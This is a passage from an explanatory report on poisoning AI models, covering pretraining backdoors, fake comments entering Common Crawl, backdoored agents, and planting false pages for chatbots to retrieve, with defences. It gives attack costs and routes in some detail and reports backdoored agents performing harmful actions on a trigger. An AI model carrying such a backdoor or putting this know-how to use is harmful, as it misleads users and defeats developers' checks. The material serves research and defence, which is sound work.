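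Both weaknesses have fixes. The publisher of an image list can include a *hash* of each image, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if the file does. The user's software then discards any image that doesn't match its hash. Six datasets adopted this after the researchers contacted their maintainers. But a hash also changes when a website harmlessly resizes a picture. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

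Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 90% of them from a badly timed or random edit. It could also delay each snapshot by a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used the domain attack. The one suspicious domain in their main check belonged to a speculator who had replaced the images with advertisements.

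Neither fix works for the web as a whole. Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Nobody has a trusted original of each page to compare with the archived copy, and no community of editors checks every change.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Poisoning that much data becomes unrealistic for large models. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the amount of poison has to grow with the model.

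The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, and also trained separate versions of the two smallest sizes on half or twice as much text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data and ran each of the 24 resulting combinations three times.

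Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger. They measured success by comparing how unpredictable the model's text was with and without the trigger.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model trained at the standard ratio and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

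The pattern also held when the researchers taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%, and success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on their share. When they gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo further training, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the same switch work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

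A likely reason is that very little honest data counteracts the poison. Hardly any honest documents contain the trigger, so hardly any honest gradients oppose what the model learns about it from the poisoned documents. Obscure videos are easy to promote for the same reason.

In the largest model, fewer than two tokens in a million were poisoned. That fraction is much closer than those in the recommender experiments to El Mhamdi's 20 accounts among two billion, which is one in 100 million. But the poisoning made the model produce gibberish after a phrase that ordinary users would never type. It did not teach the model anything false, and a reader who encountered the gibberish would notice it at once. The number 250 is therefore evidence of how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor, but it doesn't show how many pages it takes to change a chatbot's answer about vaccines, a subject with many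 honest pages.

### From a comment section to a training set

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked for a route into Common Crawl that doesn't require owning a website or editing an encyclopedia. They chose comment sections. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the probability that an attempt to comment on a random archived page puts the comment into a training set:

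$$P(\text{included}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

The first factor is the share of pages with a comment section, which was 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from a 2025 crawl. The second is the probability that the comment survives when software extracts plain text from the page's code. The third is the probability that the page then passes the filters used for Dolma 3, an openly documented training set. Simple rules on features such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, an English-language test let through 40.4% of those, and a quality test let through 47.1% of the pages that remained.

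The researchers replaced existing comments in archived pages with their own instead of posting on real websites, then ran the pages through the extraction software and filters.

The filters rejected most pages whether or not they were poisoned. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for poisoned ones. The difference was small because the filters score whole pages, and a comment is only a small part of a page. Using an AI model to rewrite comments over several rounds did not significantly improve their chances of passing. Advertisements, another way to put text on someone else's page, did not work either. They load separately from the page, and the researchers found no advertiser's text in more than a million advertising slots.

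At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training set. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated commenting. They also point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, but an attacker would have to try every page in the archive to reach 0.13%.

### Testing the figure of 190,000

The calculation treats a short comment as equal to one of the long documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, compared with 1,680 tokens per document. If the attack depends on the total amount of poison, the attacker needs 420,000 tokens, or 8,400 surviving comments, which would take more than six million attempts.

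Nobody has established whether the number of documents or the number of tokens matters more. Souly and colleagues suspect that poisoning a model requires a certain number of successive updates that include poison. If so, many short comments could work better than one would expect from their length, and the estimate of six million may be too high.

The two studies also used different kinds of text. The figure of 250 documents is for gibberish, while the inclusion rate is for fluent questions and answers. The difference matters because some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3% of the documents, but random characters survived in only 1.2%. Rewriting would therefore remove most of the gibberish but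 keep most of the fluent poison, and nobody knows how many documents a fluent attack needs.

The figure of 190,000 attempts is too high in one respect. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section, and a program could skip such pages. The attacker would then have to post only about 6,300 comments to get 250 into the training set, or about 210,000 to get 8,400 in.

But posting comments is harder than this estimate suggests. Only about 23% of the pages with comment sections accepted comments from people without an account. The estimate also leaves out moderators and spam filters. If they removed nine comments in ten before the crawler arrived, the attacker would need to post ten times as many. A well-resourced campaign could probably still post that many, so the uncertainty about what the comments would achieve is a bigger obstacle than the number needed.

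### False claims without a trigger

Graf and colleagues also tested whether such comments could change a model's preferences. They wrote short texts that favoured one company or product over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and added them to the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained without the added texts did so 52–55% of the time.

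Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so readers can calculate the amount of poison from its share of the training data. The table compares two model sizes that received similar amounts of poison. It also shows what remained of the poison's effect after *instruction tuning*, which is further training on examples of good answers. None of these examples contained poison.

| Model size | Poisoned tokens | Effect before instruction tuning | Effect after |
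|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 260,000 | +9.5 points | +5.5 points |
| 709 million parameters | 280,000 | +11.1 points | +1.5 points |
| 65 million parameters | 2.6 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 709 million parameters | 2.8 million | +17.6 points | +2.7 points |

Before instruction tuning, the same amount of poison had about the same effect on both models, although its share of the larger model's data was only a tenth as large. This suggests that the effect of planting false claims may also depend on the number of poisoned texts rather than their share. However, few web pages directly compare Boeing with Airbus, so the training data probably contained little that contradicted the poison. A great many pages contradict the claim that vaccines are dangerous.

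After instruction tuning, the effect was much weaker, especially in the larger models. In the largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, the highest dose raised the preference from 52.5% to 71.5% before tuning. After tuning, the preference was 54.0% in the poisoned model and 51.3% in the clean one. Removing the labels that marked the texts as questions and answers makes the texts harder to filter out, but in the model of this size it also eliminated the effect after tuning.

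Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, examined passages that poisoned and clean models had written about medicine. Clinical reviewers assessed how harmful the passages were without knowing which kind of model had produced them. This test is more relevant than a probability to someone who asks a chatbot about a treatment, because it assesses the kind of text a user reads.

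Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested decisions that depend on a false fact. They further trained eight existing models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements per country. They then used each model in a game with eight city cards. A simple program sent the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and picked the card that best fitted the answers.

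When Tian and Rizoiu asked about the capitals directly, the models preferred the false one in 95.8–100% of cases. In the game, false training raised the share of false capitals by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with equivalent training on true statements. False training lowered the accuracy of Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, from 88.1% to 61.7%, but the model chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. Most of the lost accuracy came from picking cities that were neither the true capital nor the false one, which a test for the planted answer alone would miss.

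The same paper also tests a false claim that had circulated online. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on the posts and prompted it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Of its 36 answers, 15 contained the claim that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on unrelated text.

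Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133. A follow-up test changed the number and the wording separately. Passages that referred to "arrests for arson" led the model to repeat that claim in more than half of its answers, even when the passages gave the correct number, 24. Passages that gave the wrong number but described the charges correctly never led it to do so. Searching a model's answers for a known false figure is therefore a poor test of whether it has learned the story around that figure.

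The posts made up 1.76% of the text in this training, about 11,000 times the poisoned share of the training data for the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained. The study is good evidence of the effects of a false story once a model has learned it, but it provides little evidence about how easily someone could teach a large model that story by publishing on the web.

### Models that act

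Language models increasingly work as *agents*, which run commands and use other software for their users. A hidden behaviour in an agent can do damage directly, whereas a false sentence has to mislead someone first. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoning the pretraining data alone could plant such a behaviour.

They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned each model into an agent using only clean data. The backdoor survived all the later training. With the more effective kind of trigger, the smallest agent carried out the harmful action at least once in 32 tries on 13% of test requests, the middle one on 52% and the largest on 93%. With the other kind, the figures were 2%, 4% and 11%. The agents performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a standard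 test of ability would not have revealed the backdoor.

A dose of 0.1% is far more than 250 documents. The researchers also tried 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, with the weaker kind of trigger. A single 4-billion-parameter model trained on them carried out the action on 1.4% of requests. An attacker may therefore need many more documents to teach a model a complicated behaviour that must survive later training than to make a model without later training produce gibberish.

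After clean training, model size had the opposite effect to the one Graf and colleagues found. Larger models kept more of the backdoor but less of the false preference. This may be because clean training never included the trigger, so nothing in it weakened the backdoor, while ordinary conversations affect how a model compares companies even when they don't mention those companies. But the two studies differed in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

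### Would a more capable learner recognise poison?

In the Future of Life Institute interview, El Mhamdi described two views about a hypothetical superintelligent AI. The first is that a system better than humans at everything must also be better at spotting poisoned data. The second is that it could still be vulnerable, because it would have to learn in a limited time and so would rely on information from others that it could not fully check. He had changed sides three times in three months, but by then strongly favoured the second view.

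The experiments with language models give some support to the second view. The same 250 documents taught both a model with 600 million parameters and one with 13 billion to produce gibberish, and backdoors in agents were stronger in larger models. These models are tiny by current standards, so they provide little evidence about the most capable ones, let alone superintelligence.

Still, ability alone might not help during pretraining, because the loss measures how well a model predicts text, whether or not the text is true. A better learner is also better at predicting a propagandist's next sentence, and doing so lowers its loss even if it has learned from other pages that the sentence is false.

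A model could learn that certain pages make a claim without repeating the claim when someone asks for advice. The weaker effect in larger models after instruction tuning is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

A developer can also use a capable model to check documents before another model trains on them. El Mhamdi's argument from time is less convincing here. Running a model on a document takes about a third as much computation as training it on that document, so checking everything once with a model of the same size would add roughly a third to the computation needed for pretraining. A smaller model would need less, but it might miss more poisoned documents.

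Claims that can't be checked by reading pose a harder problem. El Mhamdi imagined a superintelligence that visits a planet to study a strange form of life and goes home with false data, because the inhabitants agreed in advance to behave stupidly. The interviewer objected that a superintelligence would expect tricks, but expecting tricks wouldn't reveal what the inhabitants are really like. A very capable model could reject the claim that Berlin is the capital of France, because millions of documents contradict it, but it could not work out how many people the police in New South Wales had charged if every page on the subject came from someone who was lying.

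### Defences

*Filtering* works well against poison that looks strange. For example, most gibberish disappears when a language model rewrites the page. Fluent false claims are harder to filter out because they resemble the text developers want to keep. The attacks also need so few documents that a filter has to catch nearly all the poisoned pages. If 10,000 poisoned pages reach the filter and 250 are enough for an attack, it must remove more than 97.5% of them. A filter that wrongly rejects 1% of honest pages would delete ten million pages from a collection of a billion.

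Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the rest of a page, for instance by removing them or applying stricter rules to them. This would be simple and block their own attack, but it would also remove useful discussions, and an attacker could still publish whole pages. They also suggest comparing copies of the same page from different crawls and looking closely at text that visitors have recently added.

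*File hashes* provide the strongest guarantee of any of these defences, but only against changes made to a file after somebody approved it. If the file was already poisoned when it was approved, the hash will still match.

*Source vetting* means preferring publishers with a good record and giving less weight to anonymous text. Hu and colleagues argue that developers should treat the origin of pretraining data as part of an agent's security. Vetting makes an attack harder, since the attacker has to get false text into a respected source. But respected sources can also contain text from strangers, as Wikipedia does, and a short list of approved publishers would leave out much of what people know. The harm would be greatest in languages with little text online, where developers have the fewest pages to spare and an attacker needs fewer pages to dominate a subject.

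Carlini and colleagues mention accepting information only if it appears on many different websites, which avoids having to choose publishers. An attacker would then need many sites, but a false story can spread widely without the attacker's help. The claim about 183 arsonists spread far beyond the pages that first posted it, so a rule based on the number of sites might have favored it over the police's figure.

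How well *clean retraining* works depends heavily on the training data. Continued training on ordinary clean text only slowly weakened the backdoor that made a model switch to German. Souly and colleagues almost eliminated it by training directly against the behaviour, using 2,000 examples in which the model had to answer German questions in English. However, they knew which behaviour to correct, and a developer who has not discovered the backdoor would not.

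False facts can be harder to remove. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training a poisoned model on text that left out the affected countries, it gave the false capital more often, on 146 of 165 prompts instead of 121. After training on the true capitals, the model preferred the correct capital at least 96.4% of the time when asked directly, but its accuracy in the card game was 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from random picks. Clean models that had received the same correction scored 88.4%. The poisoned model scored 82.7% after correction when its original training had included the true statements alongside the false ones, which is closer to the situation on the web.

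These results come from one model and three runs, so they don't show that correction usually fails. They are still a reason for developers to test how a corrected model uses a fact, as well as whether it can state that fact. Developers can also limit the harm from a poisoned agent by requiring a person to approve risky commands before the agent runs them, which works even if nobody finds the poison.

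Training a new model from scratch without the poisoned pages would remove their influence completely, but it would cost as much as the original pretraining. The developer would also have to find the pages first, or the new model would learn from them again.

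## False pages that chatbots read while answering

A single false page can sometimes change what a chatbot tells people, even if the page is not in its training data. Popular chatbots search the web while they answer, so anyone who gets a page into their search results can have the model read it within hours.

### How retrieval works

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, describe the usual sequence:

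1. The system rewrites the user's question as search queries.
2. A search engine returns candidate pages.
3. A ranking program scores the candidates for relevance and credibility.
4. The language model receives passages from the best pages and writes an answer that cites some of them.

None of these steps changes the model's parameters. The passages are part of the model's input only while it writes that answer.

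The delay between a false page's publication and a chatbot repeating it depends mainly on how soon the search engine picks up new pages. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing firm $14 to publicise a scientific technique they had made up. The firm published 13 posts within half an hour. An hour after that, Doubao, a chatbot made by ByteDance, cited one of the posts and repeated invented details from it.

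Removing a false page can take longer to have an effect. In another test, the researchers deleted all their planted articles after 11 days, but Doubao still cited them four days later. The search systems had probably kept copies.

A false page also competes with perhaps a dozen others for influence over an answer, even though the web contains billions of pages. Of the ten systems in the study, Grok cited 52 pages per question on average, and the others cited between 6 and 15.

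### Why people call this poisoning

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the business of getting clients mentioned in AI answers. According to TechRepublic's *China Probe*, a hidden camera recorded one operator saying that the industry was "basically poisoning" AI. China's internet regulator has also classed malicious GEO marketing as a form of AI data poisoning, as Tang, Wang and colleagues report in *GEOHunter* (2026).

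The looser use makes it hard to tell what happened. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that marketing firms poison "training data", although the best-known Chinese case took only hours. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* argues that whatever a chatbot reads ends up in its training data, where the source disappears. That can happen only if a developer later trains on the page and the falsehood survives filtering and further training.

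In Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), Lian Yunbo, who works on AI at a Chinese state research institute, advises people to establish first whether the problem arose while the model was learning or while it was gathering material for an answer. The remedy depends on this, because removing a page doesn't undo what a model has already learned from it. A tester can get some idea of which it was by repeating the question with web search turned off.

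Systems that keep notes between conversations are an intermediate case. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which AI agents exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a shared imitation of the web. A few had instructions to promote a false claim. In the worst case, 96% of the other agents accepted it. When the promoters stopped, acceptance barely fell, because their articles and the other agents' memories remained. The best countermeasure reduced acceptance from 84.4% to 27.8%. No model's parameters had changed, but deleting the original articles would not have been enough to undo the damage.

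### The Apollo-9 wristband

For Chinese state television's annual programme on consumer rights, broadcast on 15 March 2026, reporters invented a smart wristband called Apollo-9, with "quantum-entanglement sensors" and an extraordinarily long battery life. According to Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, the reporters used a commercial GEO system called Liqing to publish more than a dozen promotional articles. Within hours, two mainstream chatbots were recommending the wristband.

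China Media Project (2026) adds that the articles included reviews by fictional customers and endorsements by fictional experts, and that several platforms were recommending Apollo-9 three days later. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that one chatbot also suggested the fictitious wristband to ordinary shoppers who asked it for a wristband that week.

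The programme did not name the chatbots. ByteDance said that Doubao was unaffected by such systems, which seems to conflict with the $14 test. Alibaba said that the core reasoning ability of its Qwen model was unaffected. That is probably true, but retrieved pages can mislead a model without changing its abilities.

China had no specific rules on GEO at the time, but its advertising law already required advertisers to make advertisements recognisable. On 30 April the internet regulator began a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The campaign covered data poisoning, according to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026).

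The trade survived the scandal, which made more people aware of GEO, Beijing Youth Daily found in June. Firms now sold the same service under names like "source management". Tang and colleagues provide the best measurements of the trade. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO firm, identified the accounts that published them, and then traced other accounts that promoted the same clients. In total, they found 1,985 accounts and about 466,000 apparently paid articles on three Chinese platforms. On one platform, the median account had nine followers, so its articles were very unlikely to be meant for human subscribers.

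The number of active accounts didn't fall after the broadcast, but their tactics changed. The programme had featured ranked lists of products, and the share of the network's articles titled as such lists fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. Accounts promoting one bicycle brand mostly published rankings until September, when they switched within days, mainly to articles that called rankings misleading and then explained the brand's "real" standing.

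Tang and colleagues also asked nine AI assistants questions that the network was targeting. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages that the assistants cited. Including copies on other sites and every page that mentions the client raises the figure to 20%, but some of those pages are honest coverage. In a larger set of answers, the assistants named the network's clients 52% of the time, compared with 68% for leading brands in the same categories. Many of the clients are real companies that the assistants might have named anyway. Clients with more articles were not named more often, which is a reason to doubt that the number of articles alone influences the assistants.

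### When planting works

The Apollo-9 programme was a televised demonstration, and a failed one would have been less likely to air. Controlled experiments give a better idea of how often planting false pages succeeds.

Liu and colleagues at Fudan University published 27 articles on nine platforms that AI systems often cite. The articles covered a made-up concept, a made-up product and an opinion about an existing technology debate. Each article contained invented details that the researchers could recognise in an answer. They then questioned ten AI systems every day for a week.

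| Topic | Systems that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Made-up product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages overstate how often the planting worked, because they leave out systems that never cited a planted article and the days before a system first cited one. Across all 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated an invented detail.

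Competition from other pages probably explains much of the difference. A search for a made-up concept can find little besides the planted articles. A question about which product to buy also brings up real products, and the planted opinion appeared alongside what other people had written about the debate. The researchers caution that the topics also differed in other ways.

Planting also worked for topics other than made-up concepts. In a follow-up with ten more invented topics, including foods, places and entertainment, nine showed up in at least one answer. On average, about half of the ten systems cited an article on a given topic. But these topics were all fictitious, and the researchers avoided health, finance and politics throughout. The experiments therefore don't show that anyone could change a chatbot's answer about vaccines this way, and the weak result for the opinion suggests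 it would be much harder.

How soon an article appeared in answers, if at all, also depended on the site that published it. Liu and colleagues wrote five pairs of similar articles and put one of each pair on a site that the systems often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first. On the rarely cited sites, it took at least 20 articles to get a single mention, and 40 articles on a blog that the researchers hosted themselves had no effect within a week.

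An attacker may be able to mislead a chatbot by adding a comment to an existing page instead of writing a new one. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies this attack on *deep-research agents*, which run many searches and write a long report. The agents' searches varied between questions but repeatedly returned the same discussion threads and videos. User-generated pages made up between 17% and 23% of everything that three open-source agents retrieved.

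The researchers posted nothing online. They intercepted the search results on the way to each agent and added about 13 words promoting something fictitious, such as a restaurant, to the extract from one popular user-generated page. The fictitious name can reach the report only if the search returns that page, so

$$P(\text{mention}) = P(\text{page returned}) \times P(\text{mention} \mid \text{page returned})$$

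Across all runs, the rate for the agent Co-STORM was $0.606 \times 0.506$, or about 31%. The rates for the other two agents were 37% and 22%. The rates in the paper's summary are higher, at 38–51%, because they cover only the runs in which the search returned the altered page.

Success varied greatly by subject. When the search returned the altered page, the agents recommended a fictitious roadside assistance service in 45–100% of reports, but a fictitious cryptocurrency in at most 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the language model was less likely to accept claims about an unknown currency. For weight-loss supplements, the agents never retrieved the chosen page, apparently because they relied on other sources, such as health authorities.

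All three agents used GPT-4o mini, a small and dated model, so the results may not apply to current products. The researchers could not test the attack on commercial agents without posting false comments, but they counted the citations in those agents' reports. In reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research, 12.1% of citations were to user-generated pages, compared with 0.4% in reports from OpenAI's Deep Research.

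Companies are already trying something similar. 404 Media reports that the Reddit group r/biohackers banned discussion of peptides because companies had flooded it with disguised promotion. Zhang and colleagues responded with a test of 460 questions about supplements with little good evidence behind them. In 10% of its reports, Co-STORM recommended a compound that didn't exist.

### Data voids and the Pravda network

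A *data void* is a question on which few reliable pages exist, so whatever somebody publishes dominates the results. Every invented product or concept starts out in one, including "bixonimania", an eye condition that a researcher made up and described in fake scientific papers. One of the papers even stated that it was entirely made up. NDTV reports that chatbots presented the condition as real and that a medical journal published an article citing the fake papers. After the researcher publicly explained the hoax, which gave chatbots accurate information to find, their answers began to change.

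Data voids are central to a dispute about the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in many languages. The network published millions of articles in 2024 but had few human readers, so some researchers suspected that the articles were meant for AI systems. They called this supposed strategy "LLM grooming".

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published an audit of ten leading chatbots. It tested each chatbot on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim it used a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request of the kind a propagandist might make. Of the 450 answers, 33% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% gave no information. The chatbots linked to the network in 56 answers, or about 12%.

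Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a very different conclusion later that year in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in Harvard's Misinformation Review. They found little evidence of successful grooming when they put 13 questions to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5% repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning that the claims were unverified or disputed. Most of these references came in answers to narrow questions that reputable outlets had barely covered, so the researchers concluded that the chatbots were using whatever sources they found when better ones were lacking.

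The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures of 33% and 5% suggest. Those figures measure how often chatbots endorsed false claims, which depends heavily on the questions asked. The rates of references to the network were fairly close, at 12% and 8%. Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed that a falsehood was true or asked for help in spreading it. These prompts reasonably test how a chatbot handles a hostile or misinformed user, but they don't measure how often ordinary people receive propaganda. The Harvard study is a better guide to that, although 13 questions is a small sample.

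Neither study shows that the network changed any model's parameters. A link to a recent article suggests that the chatbot retrieved the article while answering, but an answer without a link could have come from either retrieval or training.

The data-void explanation fits the planting experiments well, but it is compatible with deliberate manipulation and doesn't make the network harmless. A propagandist who invents a story is the first to publish it, so for a few hours or days there may be no reliable page that contradicts it. The experiments suggest that the network's enormous output matters less than people feared. When Liu and colleagues published 20 articles instead of one on a well-cited site, they got only about five times as many citations.

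Chatbots were still citing Russian propaganda in 2026, according to new research that Euronews covered in July in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). EU sanctions evidently don't keep an outlet's material out of chatbots' sources, though a chatbot can cite a claim without endorsing it.

Russia is not the only government to take an interest. According to Columbia Journalism Review, an advertising firm that received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts set up a website for a fake American think tank. It published about a hundred reports in nine days, apparently to make chatbots more favourable to Israel. These facts show the intention and the budget, but not whether any chatbot's answers changed.

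### Poisoning as protest

Some people plant falsehoods because they object to AI itself. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing online movement that hopes to make chatbots so unreliable that people stop using them.

The best-documented success is that of a Reddit group with 46,000 followers. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) calls the group r/poison, while Reddit's spokesperson calls it r/poisonai. Members wrote posts claiming that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after the vice president bit him. One post gave the vice president's age as 205. For a time, people who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether Trump was dead got an AI summary that repeated the rabies claim. The summary has since been corrected, which suggests that the error came from retrieval and that nobody had to retrain a model.

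Poison Fountain, a project that became public in January 2026, targets the data used to train models rather than the pages chatbots read while answering. It offers website owners subtly faulty code for AI crawlers to collect. Its anonymous organisers say they want to damage machine intelligence because they consider it a threat to humanity. Any effect would be hard to detect from outside, since developers filter their training data and models write faulty code for many other reasons.

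The main objection to protest poisoning is that it harms bystanders, since the people who read false answers are usually ordinary users with no say in how AI companies behave. Reddit took no action against the group because its posts are clearly satire. That is fair for people who read the posts on Reddit, but a summary can keep the claim and leave out the absurd details that reveal the joke. A false report of a president's death is easy to check, but a false claim about a medicine could injure someone before anybody noticed the error.

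The protest may not achieve its aim. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that such attacks are effective, but that AI companies are willing to accept some poisoned data to get Reddit's natural human language.

### Defences in the answering system

*Ranking sources* means giving established publishers more weight than anonymous accounts. An official of the China Advertising Association told Beijing Youth Daily that DeepSeek does this. Its main sources are government sites, companies' registered websites, authoritative reports and central state media. It uses licensed local and trade media as supporting evidence and treats unlicensed personal accounts as high-risk.

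DeepSeek did comparatively well in both of the Chinese studies. It cited none of the 27 articles that Liu and colleagues planted in their main experiment. In the study by Tang and colleagues, at most 5% of its cited pages had any link to the GEO network, compared with up to 38% for Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, though DeepSeek still named the network's clients in 36% of its answers. The ranking may be the reason for these results, but neither study tested this. Another possible reason is that DeepSeek spread its citations more widely than any other system Liu and colleagues examined, with only about a fifth going to its top 20 sites.

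How well a ranking of sources works depends largely on who decides it. Wenxin cited sites owned by Baidu almost 14 times as often as the other systems did, and those sites include a publishing platform open to anyone with a phone number. A company's registered website is a good source for a product's size but a poor one for its quality. Trusting state media also does not protect against a government's own propaganda. A Russian chatbot that ranked sources this way would favour the outlets that the Pravda network copies.

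The bluntest form of ranking ignores user-generated sites altogether. When Zhang and colleagues did this with Co-STORM, an automatic score for the quality of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They doubt that the score reflects the loss of content people value, such as first-hand advice on how to cancel a subscription. Filters that look for suspicious writing did badly. The planted text was more fluent than real comments, so removing odd-looking text would have tended to delete the honest comments and keep the false ones.

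A system could also *require independent confirmation*. If it reads ten pages and accepts a claim only when at least six support it, a few false pages can't determine the answer. This defense relies on the same honest-majority condition as robust aggregation, with pages in place of gradients. It fails in a data void, where the false pages may be the only ones.

It also fails if the pages are not independent. Tang and colleagues asked Wenxin to rank makers of road bikes. In two of three attempts, it described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" with a client of the GEO network as king. More than half of the 98 references behind its answers had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. Articles about that brand had appeared under 188 accounts, so a system that counted accounts would have found overwhelming agreement. Lian calls this "synthetic consensus".

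To detect a campaign of false pages, a system would have to look at who published the pages and when. Tang and colleagues found pairs of accounts that repeatedly published the same headline on different platforms, typically about half an hour apart, which independent writers would rarely do. Tang's group recommends using such signals, as do Liu and colleagues, but neither group tested a defence based on them. An attacker could respond by varying the headlines and spreading out the posts, but this would at least make campaigns slower and more expensive.

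The remaining option is to decline to answer. A chatbot that finds only a handful of recent pages from unknown accounts could tell the user so instead of recommending a wristband. None of the planting experiments tested this, but NewsGuard's regular audits hint that it might reduce errors. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of news questions that leading chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, while the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. Other things also changed, including wider use of web search, so the fall in refusals may not have caused the rise in errors.

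Refusing to answer can also keep accurate information from users. A rare disease, a new local business or the first eyewitness report of a disaster may have only a few pages about it, all of them true. Lian suggests applying strict rules only where mistakes are dangerous. On medicine, finance, public safety and major purchases, a chatbot should not give a definite answer based on a single source. On other topics, it could answer but make clear how little it found.

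## Whether poisoned outputs make the wider information supply unreliable

The false report that Donald Trump had died of rabies appeared on a real search engine. But it isn't known how many people saw it, and DuckDuckGo's answers to other questions may have been as good as ever. One successful attack is therefore weak support for the premise that poisoning has effects wide and lasting enough to make sources unreliable. Four claims need separate evidence:

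| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| An attack is possible | An experiment on a real system or a realistic copy |
| It has happened | A real attacker whose material changed real outputs |
| Many people saw the result | Records or surveys of what users asked and what they saw |
| The source became less reliable overall | Error rates on a representative sample of questions, with and without the attack |

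There is plenty of evidence that attacks are possible and some that they have happened, but much less about whom they reach or how they affect overall reliability. To measure overall reliability in one model, Tian and Rizoiu trained it on false capitals and then gave it 14,042 exam questions on many subjects. Its accuracy was 4.39 percentage points lower than before the training, but an equivalent model trained on the true capitals lost almost as much, and the 0.31-point difference could be chance. So a model can be badly wrong about one subject without becoming noticeably worse at others.

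### How many people one error can reach

Poisoned outputs could have wide effects because many people rely on the same few chatbots. A mistake in a popular chatbot can reach anyone who asks it about the subject, whereas people who read one newspaper may never see a mistake printed in another.

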